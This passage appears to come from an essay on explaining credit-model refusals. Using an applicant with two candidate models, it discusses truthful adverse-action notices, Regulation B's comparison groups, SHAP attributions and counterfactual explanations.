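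If the bank uses model A, card use is the true main reason. Model B doesn't change that, because the American and European rules both concern the decision the bank actually made. For the same reason, the bank can't give her a more convenient explanation based on model B. If it told her that the main reason was "length of employment", she might wait a year and apply again, only to score 46. Paying down her card to 48% of the limit would have got her the loan.

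The order of the reasons can change even when the model stays the same. Regulation B's commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose people who only just pass under model A use 68% of their card limit and have been in their jobs for seven years, on average. Compared with them, the applicant loses 6 points for card use and 10 for time in her job, so time in her job is now the first reason. The bank can list both reasons and state which comparison it used, since there are only two factors. But if the model had 40 factors and the notice had room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine which ones she sees.

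A truthful notice could tell her that:

- the bank's model refused her application;
- her card use and time in her job both lowered her score compared with the average applicant, and card use lowered it more;
- the model would have approved her at 48% card use if everything else had stayed the same.

Anyone with access to the model can check these statements. Regulation B doesn't require the last one, although it is probably the most useful to her. If the bank used a neural network and estimated the attributions by random sampling, it would also need to draw enough samples that the main reasons stopped changing between runs.

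The bank could not truthfully say in the notice that high card use makes her likely to default, since the model captures only an association and an equally accurate model gives it little weight. The bank also could not promise her a loan next time. If it has switched to model B by the time she has paid her card down to 48%, she will score about 57 and be refused again.

The applicant might object that the bank chose model A, which requires her to pay down debt, when model B would only require her to wait a year. Thackshanaramana fairly criticises audits that report the chosen model's SHAP values without checking whether another accurate model would give different reasons, but the same criticism of the bank's notice to her would be unfair. To judge whether the choice was reasonable, an examiner would need both models' results on the bank's own applicants, including whom each refuses and how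 many of those it approves later default.
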